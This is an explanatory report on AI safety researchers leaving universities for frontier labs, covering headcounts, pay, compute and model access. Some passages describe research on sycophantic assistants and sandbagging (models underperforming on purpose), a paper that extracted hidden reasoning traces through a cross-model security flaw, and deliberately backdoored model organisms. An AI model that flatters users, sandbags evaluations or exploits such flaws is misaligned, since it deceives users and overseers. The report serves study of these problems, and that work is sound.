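# The move of AI safety researchers from universities to AI companies, and its effect on independent safety research

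## Where AI safety research is done

AI safety researchers study how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Their work includes making the systems do what people intend, testing them for dangerous behaviour and understanding how they work inside. In 2015 perhaps a few dozen people did this research, at a handful of universities and small non-profits. A good part of the field now works at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Many of those people trained in a university safety group, meaning a professor's research group or a university centre whose main subject is AI safety. Some of the professors have also moved to the labs. How much this matters depends largely on what researchers can do at one kind of employer but not at another.

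### What the researchers do

Alignment training is the attempt to make a model behave as people intend. Usually, human raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the preference model, learns from their choices to predict which answer a person would like better. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score well. But people sometimes prefer the wrong answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied this problem in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which is featured on *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the home page of MATS, a fellowship for new safety researchers. They gave five leading assistants four kinds of writing task and found that all five tended to tell users what the users already believed. In the preference data, answers that matched the user's views were more likely to win. Raters and preference models also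 sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one, so training for higher scores could make an assistant less truthful.

People who test for dangerous abilities want to know what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. They might ask it to find a flaw in a piece of software and write code that exploits it, give it the tools it would need, and count how often it succeeds. METR, a non-profit in California, runs tests of this kind, and one MATS alumnus worked for it as a contractor on a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the testers may have prompted the model badly or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has published a paper on detecting this, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

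Interpretability is the study of how a model works inside. Text passing through a language model produces, at each layer, a long list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. Researchers would like to read off from the list what the model is representing, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron of its own. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which MATS lists among the projects that grew out of its programme, describes a way to unpick this. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations $x$ as a weighted sum of directions:

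$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

Here $m$ is larger than the number of neurons, and training penalises the weights $f_i$ so that nearly all of them are zero for any piece of text. Researchers then collect the passages on which a particular weight is large and check whether they have something in common. This requires access to the model's activations, so nobody can do it on a model they can only send questions to.

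### Four kinds of employer

Most safety researchers work for a university, a frontier lab, a non-profit or a government institute. The table shows the usual arrangement at each. "Model access" in the fourth column means what a researcher can do with a model, from sending it questions to inspecting its internal workings, training data or unreleased versions.

| Employer | Who pays | Who picks the questions | Model access | How results come out |
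|---|---|---|---|---|
| University safety group | Research grants, philanthropists, the university | The professor, together with the doctoral students | Full for openly released models; questions only for most commercial ones | Papers, when the group thinks they are ready |
| Frontier lab | The company, out of investment and sales | Research leads, within the company's priorities | The company's own models, including unreleased ones, though this varies by team | Papers, blog posts and safety reports, after the company's internal review |
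| Non-profit | Mostly philanthropic foundations | Its leaders, within what funders will support | As at a university, plus early access where a lab grants it | Papers and public reports; agreements with labs can restrict some details |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Officials and research leads, within a remit from ministers | Early access where a lab agrees to it | Some public reports; some findings go only to the lab or to other officials |

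The boundaries leak. A few start-ups, such as the interpretability company Goodfire, fit none of the rows. Researchers at labs also mentor outsiders, and access can travel with the mentoring: Dan Valentine, a MATS alumnus now at Anthropic, credits a mentor with "getting access to more models or to lots of compute budget" for the fellows. (Compute is the processing time that experiments use up, and it is expensive.)

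*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, an August 2026 paper by Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, shows what outsiders with ordinary access are missing. Leading models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and this text is useful to anyone studying why a model did what it did. The leading providers now hide it, partly to protect their intellectual property, and send the customer an encrypted block instead. The researchers found that they could give a block produced by one model to a weaker, less guarded model from the same company and get it to print the reasoning in plain text. This worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers' access therefore depended on a security flaw, which they reported to the companies and which the companies had good reason to fix.

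### How the university groups began

Individual academics had worked on the risks of advanced AI before 2016, but the first large American university centre for technical research on them dates from that year. The University of California, Berkeley announced its Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) on 29 August 2016, according to the centre's news archive. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, headed it. Most of the money came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its grant notice, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), lists a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. The foundation's stated reason was that it expected an academic centre to help establish AI safety as a research subject and make it easier for researchers to learn about it and take it up.

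The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence started as a network of established professors. *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (TerraSwarm, 2016), a notice from a research programme that also funded Abbeel, names Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. It also mentions smaller grants from the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. The centre's first agenda was value alignment, which *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) describes as training AI systems and robots to work out what a person really wants, instead of relying only on what someone programmed in at the start.

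Other groups followed, usually formed around one professor. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who earned his doctorate at Berkeley under Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, started the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT in 2021. David Krueger built a group at Cambridge. At Toronto, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the sycophancy paper, moved to safety from other machine learning research. Stanford has had a Center for AI Safety since 2018, and Yaodong Yang has led a group at Peking University since 2022.

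New York University's AI safety group lasted only from 2022 to 2024. Samuel Bowman, a language technology specialist at the university, announced it on an NYU site, arguing that progress on large language models had been fast and chaotic, that the harm could be catastrophic, and that "it doesn't look like we're prepared to manage that risk." Bowman now works on technical safety at Anthropic and is on long-term leave from NYU, with the option of returning as an associate professor.

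### Fellowships alongside the doctorate

A doctorate takes four to six years, and few professors have been available to supervise one in AI safety, so short fellowships developed as another way to train researchers. The best documented is MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a non-profit that has paired new researchers with experienced mentors since late 2021. For summer 2026, MATS offered a 12-week fellowship in Berkeley, in London or remotely, with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of compute, housing and a research manager. The mentors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from non-profits and the UK institute. About three quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

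MATS reports, in figures that cover only safety researchers, that it had taken in 631 people by September 2026, up from 446 at the start of the year, and that 75% of its alumni work in the field. It also moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, as MATS (2026) announced with its first autumn intake. According to the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% counting only applicants who finished every stage. One critic in that discussion doubted that selection had improved, complaining that half of recent fellows could not say why AI might be an existential risk, but allowed that they might be better machine-learning researchers than the early ones.

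Fellowships mostly supplement degrees. According to MATS, 48% of the 63 people in its winter 2023–24 cohort were studying for a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree at the time. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) quotes a former fellow who had returned to Imperial College London to turn an idea from the programme into a doctoral project. Johannes Treutlein has been through three of the four kinds of employer. He joined MATS in the summer of 2022 under a mentor who then worked at a non-profit, studied for a doctorate at the Berkeley centre, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024, testing whether its alignment methods hold up. A fellow can therefore meet a lab's researchers, and work under one, well before finishing a degree.

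### How many people there are

Stephen McAleese published the most detailed public headcount in September 2025. It covers only safety work and is measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time people count as one. McAleese found about 620 FTEs in technical AI safety at 68 active organisations, though another version of the count lists 604 at 67. He found roughly 500 more in policy, governance and advocacy. The equivalent estimates for 2022 were 300 FTEs in technical safety and 100 in policy, governance and advocacy.

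McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then checked each one's staff page, LinkedIn and published work to arrive at a number that McAleese described as an intuitive guess. The resulting growth rate of 21% a year for technical FTEs is less reliable than the total, because the model assumes that every organisation has had its present size since it was founded. This puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. A reader who had been around in 2015 objected that the early figures were too high, and McAleese agreed.

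Taken at face value, the list shows that universities had more safety researchers than the frontier labs in 2025. The labs had 90 FTEs, about 15% of the technical total, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Professors' groups and university centres had around 125, or 20%. The largest were Stanford's centre with 20, Krueger's group with 15 and David Bau's interpretability group with 12; Berkeley's centre and the MIT group had 10 each. The UK AI Security Institute, with 50, was the biggest single employer on the list. Most of the rest worked at non-profits, training programmes and start-ups.

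Both of those figures are probably too low. A member of the Berkeley centre commented that its true number was about 18, rather than the listed 10, and that the count covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It leaves out academics who work on safety full time in ordinary computer science departments. The same commenter noticed that many Chinese groups were missing, and Toronto has no entry either. McAleese accepted the main point and had suspected something similar before, guessing in an earlier answer in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that academic safety work had grown faster than the new non-profits. If every university group were undercounted as badly as Berkeley's, the 125 would become 225, but one centre is weak evidence about the others.

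The lab figures have the same weakness, and it may be worse. McAleese counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that this could miss many employees who spend part of their time on it. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people.

No full recount for 2026 seems to exist, and a list of organisations will tend to miss the researchers outside dedicated safety organisations, who account for most of the recent growth in safety papers. The closest update covers only the companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated their safety staff and concluded that all of them "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". That would still be a few hundred people, compared with McAleese's figure of 90. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Reports put OpenAI's safety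 staff at roughly 200, compared with McAleese's figure of 15, and the larger figure may well include people who moderate content or write policy as well as researchers.

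## The kinds of move and how many people have made them

McAleese's headcount records where safety researchers worked in 2025, but not where they came from. A professor can move to a frontier lab by resigning, taking leave or holding both jobs at once. A younger researcher can join one straight after a doctorate or through a fellowship such as MATS. What the university loses depends on the kind of move, and some kinds hardly show up in the statistics, nearly all of which cover AI researchers in general.

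### Professors

When a professor resigns, the teaching stops and the doctoral students need a new supervisor, but the department can advertise the job. Ben Levinstein was an associate professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where he worked on decision theory and the philosophy of AI. According to *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, he first went to Anthropic on leave, then decided to resign from Illinois in autumn 2026 and stay at the company. In reply to a question in the post about whether any tenured philosopher had left for an AI company before, one reader named Lisa Miracchi Titus, who had given up a tenured post at the University of Denver to work at Meta.

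A professor on a leave of absence works elsewhere but keeps the university post. The department loses the professor's teaching, as it would after a resignation, but it usually can't hire a permanent replacement because the professor may come back. For a small research group, this can be worse than a resignation. With Samuel Bowman on leave at Anthropic, New York University has lost its safety group, and his leave hasn't opened a post for someone who might start another.

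Many of the prominent professors whom AI companies hired in 2026 went on leave. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) names four recent recruits to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of whom kept their university posts. Three of them, Chad Jones of Stanford, Alexander Imas of Chicago and Anton Korinek of Virginia, are economists who study how AI will affect jobs, which is outside safety research. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, still worries about losing faculty to AI. She said so in September 2026, when Jones and a colleague, Andrew Hall, were both due to be away for the year (*Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, The News International, 2026).

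The fourth recruit was Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and a few minutes later announced plans to join OpenAI's safety division. Tsimerman is known for number theory, and no university safety group lost a member to this move. Because some of the labs' new safety staff had not worked in the field before, the growth of the labs' safety teams is a poor guide to how much the university groups have shrunk.

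How much a university loses when a professor takes leave depends on whether the professor returns. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the technology news site The Information that ideally academics learn things in industry that they could not have learned at a university, then bring them back to their students. But he expects most of his colleagues who have gone to AI labs on leave to stay there, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of that reporting. That is one professor's guess, and the closest thing to a measurement comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, in which Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) used payroll records to follow 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. About 70% of those who left a university were still in industry five years later. That figure includes people who had no post to return to because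 they had resigned or had just finished a doctorate. Professors on leave presumably return more often, though the data end in 2021 and may not describe the present wave.

A joint post, in which one person works for a university and a company at the same time, takes the least away from the university. The professor can go on teaching and supervising, and the students may get a contact at the company. Roger Grosse has worked for both Toronto and Anthropic, and Anca Dragan, one of the first professors at the Berkeley centre, for both Berkeley and Google DeepMind. However, a professor who spends three days a week at a company has only two left for students.

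Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that before ChatGPT, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta commonly let senior academics keep their university jobs at least part-time. Some professors had noticed no change since then, but one at New York University thought that competition for talent had made these joint posts rarer.

Payroll records give an incomplete count of academic AI researchers with second jobs. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% held one in 2017–21, up from 9.9% in 2001–16, while the share among scientists in general did not change. The data end before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and they leave out anyone a company pays as a consultant. The study also assigns people to whichever job pays more, so a professor who earns more from an AI company than from a university counts as working in industry and is not included in the 11.5%.

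It can be hard for outsiders to tell which kind of move a researcher has made. Bo Li, who studies how machine-learning systems fail under attack, went from Illinois to Meta in July 2026. Sanmi Koyejo went from Stanford to Meta the same month, and it was unclear at the time whether Koyejo would keep teaching or take full leave. This matters to students such as the Koyejo doctoral student who had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, because they still need someone to read their drafts and debate their ideas.

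### Students and fellows

When a new graduate takes a job at an AI company, the university loses no teaching staff and records no departure, because the student was due to leave anyway. The loss comes later, when a university tries to appoint an assistant professor in AI safety and has few people to interview. Without that professor, it can't offer doctoral places in the subject, which leaves even fewer candidates for future posts.

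Some students leave for companies before they finish their doctorates. In a 2024 survey by MATS, one former fellow reported accepting a job at Anthropic, on a team that builds deliberately misaligned models to study them, and planning to pause a doctorate "for the foreseeable future". When a student leaves early, the supervisor has a half-finished project and has already spent the money. Naomi Saphra, an incoming assistant professor at Boston University, received many emails from prospective doctoral students months before the deadline. She planned to consider how likely each applicant was to leave early for a company as well as how good they were, according to The Information. If other professors do the same, the companies' hiring already affects who gets a doctoral place, including among students who would have stayed.

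Entry through a fellowship often isn't a move from a university. Of the 72 former fellows who answered the MATS survey, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, another 40% had a master's and 20% had a doctorate. Someone who goes from a bachelor's degree to a fellowship and then to a lab has never held a university research post, so the university loses at most a doctoral applicant. This doesn't apply to fellows who are already doctoral students. One wrote that the programme had slightly strained relations with their supervisor, because it meant going away for a while to do something unrelated to the thesis.

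### How much of the field works in industry

Three sources track the wider movement of AI researchers from universities to companies, and none separates safety researchers from the rest. Akcigit and colleagues matched people who had published academic papers to the job records that US states collect for unemployment insurance. They counted people as AI researchers if they had published mostly in AI or a neighbouring subject, such as computer vision or data science. People therefore stay in the data when they stop publishing, as many do after joining a company. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) matches about 150,000 authors from computer science conferences around the world to their online career profiles. Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, reports where people with new AI doctorates go. The Chinese technology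 outlet 爱范儿 quotes its figures in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026).

| Source | People covered | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akcigit and colleagues | AI researchers in the US | Work in industry | 48% (2001) | 68% (2019) |
| AI Index, from 爱范儿 | New AI doctorates | Go to industry | 40.9% (2011) | 70.7% (2022) |
| AI Index, from 爱范儿 | New AI doctorates | Go to academia | 41.6% (2011) | 20% (2022) |
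| Miserocchi and colleagues | Computer science authors three years after a doctorate | Work in academia | 61% (2005) | 47% (2020) |
| Miserocchi and colleagues | Computer science authors three years after a doctorate | Work at one of six large technology firms | 5% (2005) | 11% (2020) |

All of these sources show the same trend, but their figures differ widely. The AI Index reports that only a fifth of new AI PhDs went to academia in 2022, while Miserocchi and colleagues found that nearly half of the PhDs in their sample did in 2020. Two years can't explain a gap that large. The second sample covers all of computer science and many countries, and people outside AI have had fewer offers from companies. The figure quoted for "the share of AI graduates who go to industry" can therefore vary greatly depending on the source.

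The 68% needs even more care, because Akcigit and colleagues use "industry" for every employer that is not a college, university or similar school, including hospitals and non-profits. A safety researcher who left Berkeley for the non-profit METR would be counted as moving to industry, just like one who left for OpenAI. This probably makes little difference for AI as a whole, but it could matter a lot in AI safety, where non-profits and the UK institute employ a large part of the field.

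In the same study, the yearly rate at which academic AI researchers move to industry is 3.4% in the latest data, up from 2.2%. If everyone faced that rate every year and nobody returned, about 29% of a department would be gone after ten years. In practice, the risk is concentrated among researchers under 40, whose rate rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. This is partly because the study counts people as researchers from their first paper. A doctoral student employed by the university as a teaching assistant who graduates and joins Google therefore adds as much to the rate as a professor who leaves for industry. There are many more such students than professors, so 3.4% is not the rate at which universities lose faculty.

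The frontier labs are also hard to find in these data. Miserocchi and colleagues track only Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Akcigit and colleagues divide employers by age and size, and they found that after 2017 young researchers went increasingly to firms more than 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate of such moves rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate of moves to newer or smaller firms stayed flat. Some of this rise may be due to how the groups are defined, because Google turned 20 in 2018. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, the last year of the data, so both would be counted among the newer or smaller firms. The study therefore can't show what happened once those two companies began hiring on a large scale.

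Counts of professors are smaller and rougher. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduces a tally by the economists Gofman and Jin, who found that 42 AI professors left North American universities for industry in 2018 and 33 in 2019. Of those 33, 28 had tenure. The Atlantic, as quoted by 爱范儿, made a rough count of more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies in 2026. These figures don't show whether professors are leaving faster than in 2018, although Gonzalez and other first-hand observers are sure that they are. The Atlantic counted everyone at the four companies, whenever they had arrived, while Gofman and Jin counted each year's departures to any company. The Atlantic's count also seems to include people from outside computer science, since the companies have been hiring physicists, economists and philosophers.

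### Who goes

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki et al., 2025) used a large open database of publications to study which researchers leave universities for companies. Young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move, particularly to the big technology firms. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites the paper's estimate that the most cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than researchers ten years into theirs with an average number of citations.

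This number compares people who differ in both career stage and citations, so it doesn't show how much either matters alone. It is also a ratio, so the actual chances depend on the baseline. If the veteran's chance of moving were one in a thousand, the young star's would be one in ten, which is high but far from certain. Sources also report different sample sizes. Sanders and Schneier put the sample at nearly seven million papers, whereas *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a review of the literature, reports 1.7 million papers by 143,000 researchers. The larger figure may include papers outside AI.

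Miserocchi and colleagues have better evidence on how the companies find these people. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, publishes both accepted and rejected papers with their referees' scores. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper there between 2017 and 2020, the researchers compared authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers had similar scores but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six large firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Acceptance made male students more likely to join a top firm and female students more likely to get a tenure-track job at a university.

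The comparison depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have had similar careers, which is fairly believable because referees' scores are noisy near the cut-off. If it holds, training students well makes a university less likely to keep them, because the paper that would get a student shortlisted for a professorship also brings the student to a company's attention. Safety groups send papers to the same conferences, so their students are probably exposed to the same effect, though the study did not analyze them separately.

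### What the figures for safety researchers can bear

In 2024, MATS ran the main survey of people who entered the field through a fellowship. MATS sent it to alumni of its first four programmes, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 46% replied. Of the 72 respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control (methods for keeping an AI system from doing damage even if its aims are bad). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on making AI systems more capable.

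The first two groups add up to 78% of respondents still in safety research, but only 46% of alumni responded, which implies that roughly 85 of about 157 did not. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 stayed in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably somewhat below 78%, since people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a form about it. The report contains a small sign of this, as two more alumni who described their work as building capabilities answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. They bring the number in that group to three, two of whom worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. MATS also had a stake in the result, as it asked for donations at the end of the same report. Its more recent figure, that 75% of all alumni work in the field, is close to the old one but comes from the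 same organisation.

The survey's categories are a bigger problem for measuring who moves to the labs. "Working on alignment or control" could describe an employee of Anthropic, a doctoral student at Oxford or a member of a non-profit. The 49% is therefore an upper limit on the share of respondents who were doing safety research at a frontier lab in 2024, and the true share may be much lower. Many respondents said they were pursuing an academic career or considering government work, so not all fellows were heading for the labs. The survey also covers the early cohorts, from before the programme grew to its present size and before the labs' recent hiring.

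None of these studies follows the graduates of university safety groups. The economists have no category for safety research, and the MATS survey covers alumni of a fellowship, many of whom joined without ever belonging to such a group. Even with a safety category, the economists would miss some safety researchers, because both large datasets include only people found through academic papers. Someone who had published only on LessWrong, an online forum, would be in neither dataset, and posts there were the most common kind of publication among MATS respondents.

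Every kind of move has happened in AI safety, and the wider AI field has shifted towards companies, with younger people most likely to go. It is unclear what share of safety graduates joins a frontier lab, whether that share is rising, or whether they go more often than other AI graduates. They might go more often because safety researchers may want access to unreleased models more than most people do, and the labs have whole teams for them to join. But they can also work for non-profits and government institutes that have no close equivalent in the rest of AI, and some of them object to the labs on principle.

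The numbers are also small. McAleese's list has about 125 full-time equivalents in university safety groups. At the general rate of 3.4% a year, these groups would lose about four people. One professor leaving with three students would double that, so even a perfect count for a single year would give almost no information about the trend.

A proper study would not be very hard to do. It would need a list of everyone who has been a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher since 2016 in the groups at Berkeley, MIT, Cambridge, Toronto and a few other places, which is probably a few hundred people. For each person, it would record the first job afterwards and the job five years on, counting labs, non-profits and government institutes separately. For professors, it would also record whether they had resigned, gone on leave or split their time, and whether they came back.

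## Why researchers go

There seems to be no large survey of safety researchers' reasons for leaving universities, and job records show only that they left. The evidence consists of payroll data on AI researchers in general, one set of interviews, and public statements by a few people who moved or stayed. The statements need some caution, because a professor who leaves partly for the money may prefer to cite access to computing power.

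### Pay

Pay is the best-measured of the possible causes, though the data cover AI researchers in general, not safety researchers specifically. Akcigit and colleagues found that an AI researcher in US industry needed about $595,000 a year to be in the top 1% of earners in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. At universities, the threshold rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap between industry and universities grew by about 400%, from roughly $294,000 to $1.5 million, compared with 75% for scientists in all fields.

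Most researchers earn far less than this, and in 2011–21 the typical gap between industry and university pay was tens of thousands of dollars a year. Men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 at universities, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. These are geometric means, which a few huge salaries affect less than they would an ordinary average. The university figures are also lower because they include doctoral students and part-time teachers.

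Akcigit and colleagues also followed individuals who changed jobs between 2004 and 2018, because comparing two groups of people doesn't show what any one person would gain by moving. Since most people who change jobs get a raise, they compared people who left a university for industry with people of the same age and field who moved between academic employers in the same year. Three years after the move, the difference in log earnings between the groups had grown by 0.49, so the people who went to industry were earning 63% more than the comparison would predict ($e^{0.49} - 1 \approx 0.63$). Someone who would have earned $120,000 after moving to another university would have earned about $196,000 in industry. For scientists in general, the premium was 23%.

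The largest offers came later. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). That researcher had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers, which isn't safety work. The research group Epoch AI roughly estimated that annual pay ranges from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for a star at a company. A New York University professor told Fortune (2025) that companies were offering academics millions of dollars to commit full-time, but it is unclear how many safety researchers have had offers that large.

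Company shares, which universities can't match, make the real pay gap larger than the payroll data suggest. The study counts shares once an employee owns them outright and options once the employee uses them, but it leaves out unused options and any later rise in value. This matters most at a fast-growing company that hasn't yet listed on a stock exchange. If a new employee receives shares worth $500,000 and the company's value quadruples before it lists, those shares are then worth $2 million, ignoring dilution.

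Sarah Soule, the Stanford business dean, said the prospect of stock listings was one of the things drawing professors away, according to The News International. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and the newsletter *AI #195* mentioned the listing that day (Zvi, 2026). New recruits there can no longer hope for a jump in value from the listing itself. Existing staff will find it easier to sell their shares, which may make some more willing to take a lower-paid job elsewhere, but it is too early to tell.

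University leave rules also make it easier for professors to accept company salaries. Stanford lets tenured professors take two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector, so they can earn a company salary before deciding whether to resign.

There is strong evidence that the pay gap is large, but much weaker evidence that it is why safety researchers move. Many people in university safety groups have skills that technology companies were already paying well for, so they had presumably turned down higher pay before they moved. Company offers may have become too large to turn down, but the payroll data can't show that.

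### Computing power

Professors who talk publicly about leaving tend to mention computing power more than pay. 爱范儿 reports that when Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind, she made clear that she needed the data, computing power and budget for safety research on the most advanced models. This account is second-hand, but it is about a safety researcher, unlike most of the evidence on motives. Joey Gonzalez, the Berkeley computer scientist who expects most colleagues on leave to stay in industry, gave a similar reason. In 张's summary, Gonzalez said that anyone who had used a company's resources would find it very hard to return to a university and work with graduate students who have little equipment.

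AI companies already have computing clusters and engineers, while a university researcher with an idea for a large experiment may have to apply for money, buy equipment, hire engineers and then wait for a turn on a shared cluster. According to 爱范儿, academic groups working alone built about 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s, but have built less than 10% in the 2020s.

OpenAI has published a figure that gives some idea of the difference in cost. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices a customer would pay. Over 220 working days this would be:

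$$\$2{,}400 \times 220 = \$528{,}000$$

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of computer science at US universities, has offered up to $600,000 over as long as three years for a small AI safety project. Spread over three years, the maximum is $200,000 a year, which has to cover a student's pay and the university's overheads as well as computing. A researcher whose AI use matched the OpenAI median would spend more than two and a half times that on AI alone. Even the Berkeley centre's founding grant of $1.1 million a year would have covered AI use for only two such researchers, with almost nothing left for salaries. The $12,000 of computing that MATS gives each fellow for 12 weeks would last one of them five days.

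This comparison probably overstates what a professor is missing. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices to run its own models, and people use more of something when they don't pay for it themselves. A professor with an extra $528,000 would probably spend much of it on staff. The figure also covers OpenAI's researchers in general, and safety researchers there may use more or less than the median. But the comparison leaves out the cost of training models for experiments, which can be much higher than the cost of using finished ones.

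The figure will also soon be out of date. In mid-August the median researcher was using a little over $600 a day, or about $132,000 a year (Fortune, 2026). A well-funded professor could have matched that for one or two people. Usage roughly quadrupled in about two months, which fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. So this gap can't explain why anyone moved in 2023 or 2024, although a shortage of chips for training might.

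Universities are trying to buy some of the resources that AI companies have. Stanford signed an agreement with Anthropic in summer 2026 to give students and professors access to its Claude models. But Soule said that this wasn't enough for AI research and that the costs were rising.

Computing power can't have been the main constraint on some researchers' previous work. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California, who went to Google DeepMind on leave in March 2026, had been studying how to train small open models. The economists and the mathematician whom Tiku described came from subjects that need little computing. They may have gone because they wanted to start work that needs more, or for other reasons.

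### Access to models

Researchers outside a company can't buy a copy of a model it keeps private, even if they can afford the computing power to run it. How much this limits their safety research depends on the question. They can study many questions using only an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model, inspect its activations or train it further.

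| Question | What the researcher needs | Can an outsider study it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a commercial assistant flatter its users? | To send it questions | Yes, as an ordinary customer |
| Does a new interpretability method find real features? | A model's activations | Yes, on an open-weight model |
| Does safety training remove a bad habit that researchers planted on purpose? | To train a model further | Yes, on an open-weight model, though a stronger model might behave differently |
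| When in training did a behaviour first appear? | Saved copies from the training run, and ideally the training data | Only for the few models whose developers publish them |
| Is a company's next model safe to release? | The unreleased model, preferably also without its safeguards | Only if the company agrees |
| Do a company's safeguards work on the AI agents its own staff use? | Unreleased models and records of how staff use them | Only if the company agrees |

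The third question in the table involves what researchers call a model organism, a model they deliberately train to have a fault, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. A doctoral student could train an open-weight model to write secure code except when the prompt mentions a particular company, then check whether ordinary safety training removes the exception. The student would learn whether the training can fail and perhaps how. But someone has to repeat the experiment at a lab to find out whether the training fails on that lab's newest model.

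*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay for people considering jobs at the labs, says that the work that benefits most from a lab's models and infrastructure includes model organisms, tests of whether a model has crossed a danger threshold in the company's safety policy, and scalable oversight, which is the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't check unaided. It adds that interpretability has been moving towards experiments that need more computing power. But researchers don't always need a lab's resources to do work that benefits from them. People outside the labs can study scalable oversight, for example, by having a weaker model supervise a stronger one and measuring how often the weaker one misses a mistake.

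Chandar and Frazier (2026) write in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of anything the public has. If a safety problem appears only in more capable models, researchers at the labs can start studying it months before everyone else.

Many researchers expect the gap to grow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people at labs, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Views were more evenly split in the 20 clearest answers about models that could speed up AI research. Half expected the labs to keep these models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would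 depend on factors such as the company or government policy.

The interviewees who expected secrecy mostly thought that a company would not want to help its competitors, or would rather use its limited computing power for its own research than sell it to customers. Those who expected release pointed out that companies have to show investors growing revenue. A safety researcher who finds the first group more convincing has a reason to join a company now, before the most interesting models become harder to access from outside.

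### Time

University research projects can be slow to start. The NSF aims to answer most proposals within six months, and doctoral students usually start in September after applying the previous winter. A professor who applies for a grant in January might hear back in July and, if the project needs a new student, wait until September of the following year for that student to arrive, so the work would not properly begin for 20 months. This is closer to a bad case than a typical one, because private foundations are sometimes faster than the NSF, and a professor who already has an available student and some spare money can start the same week.

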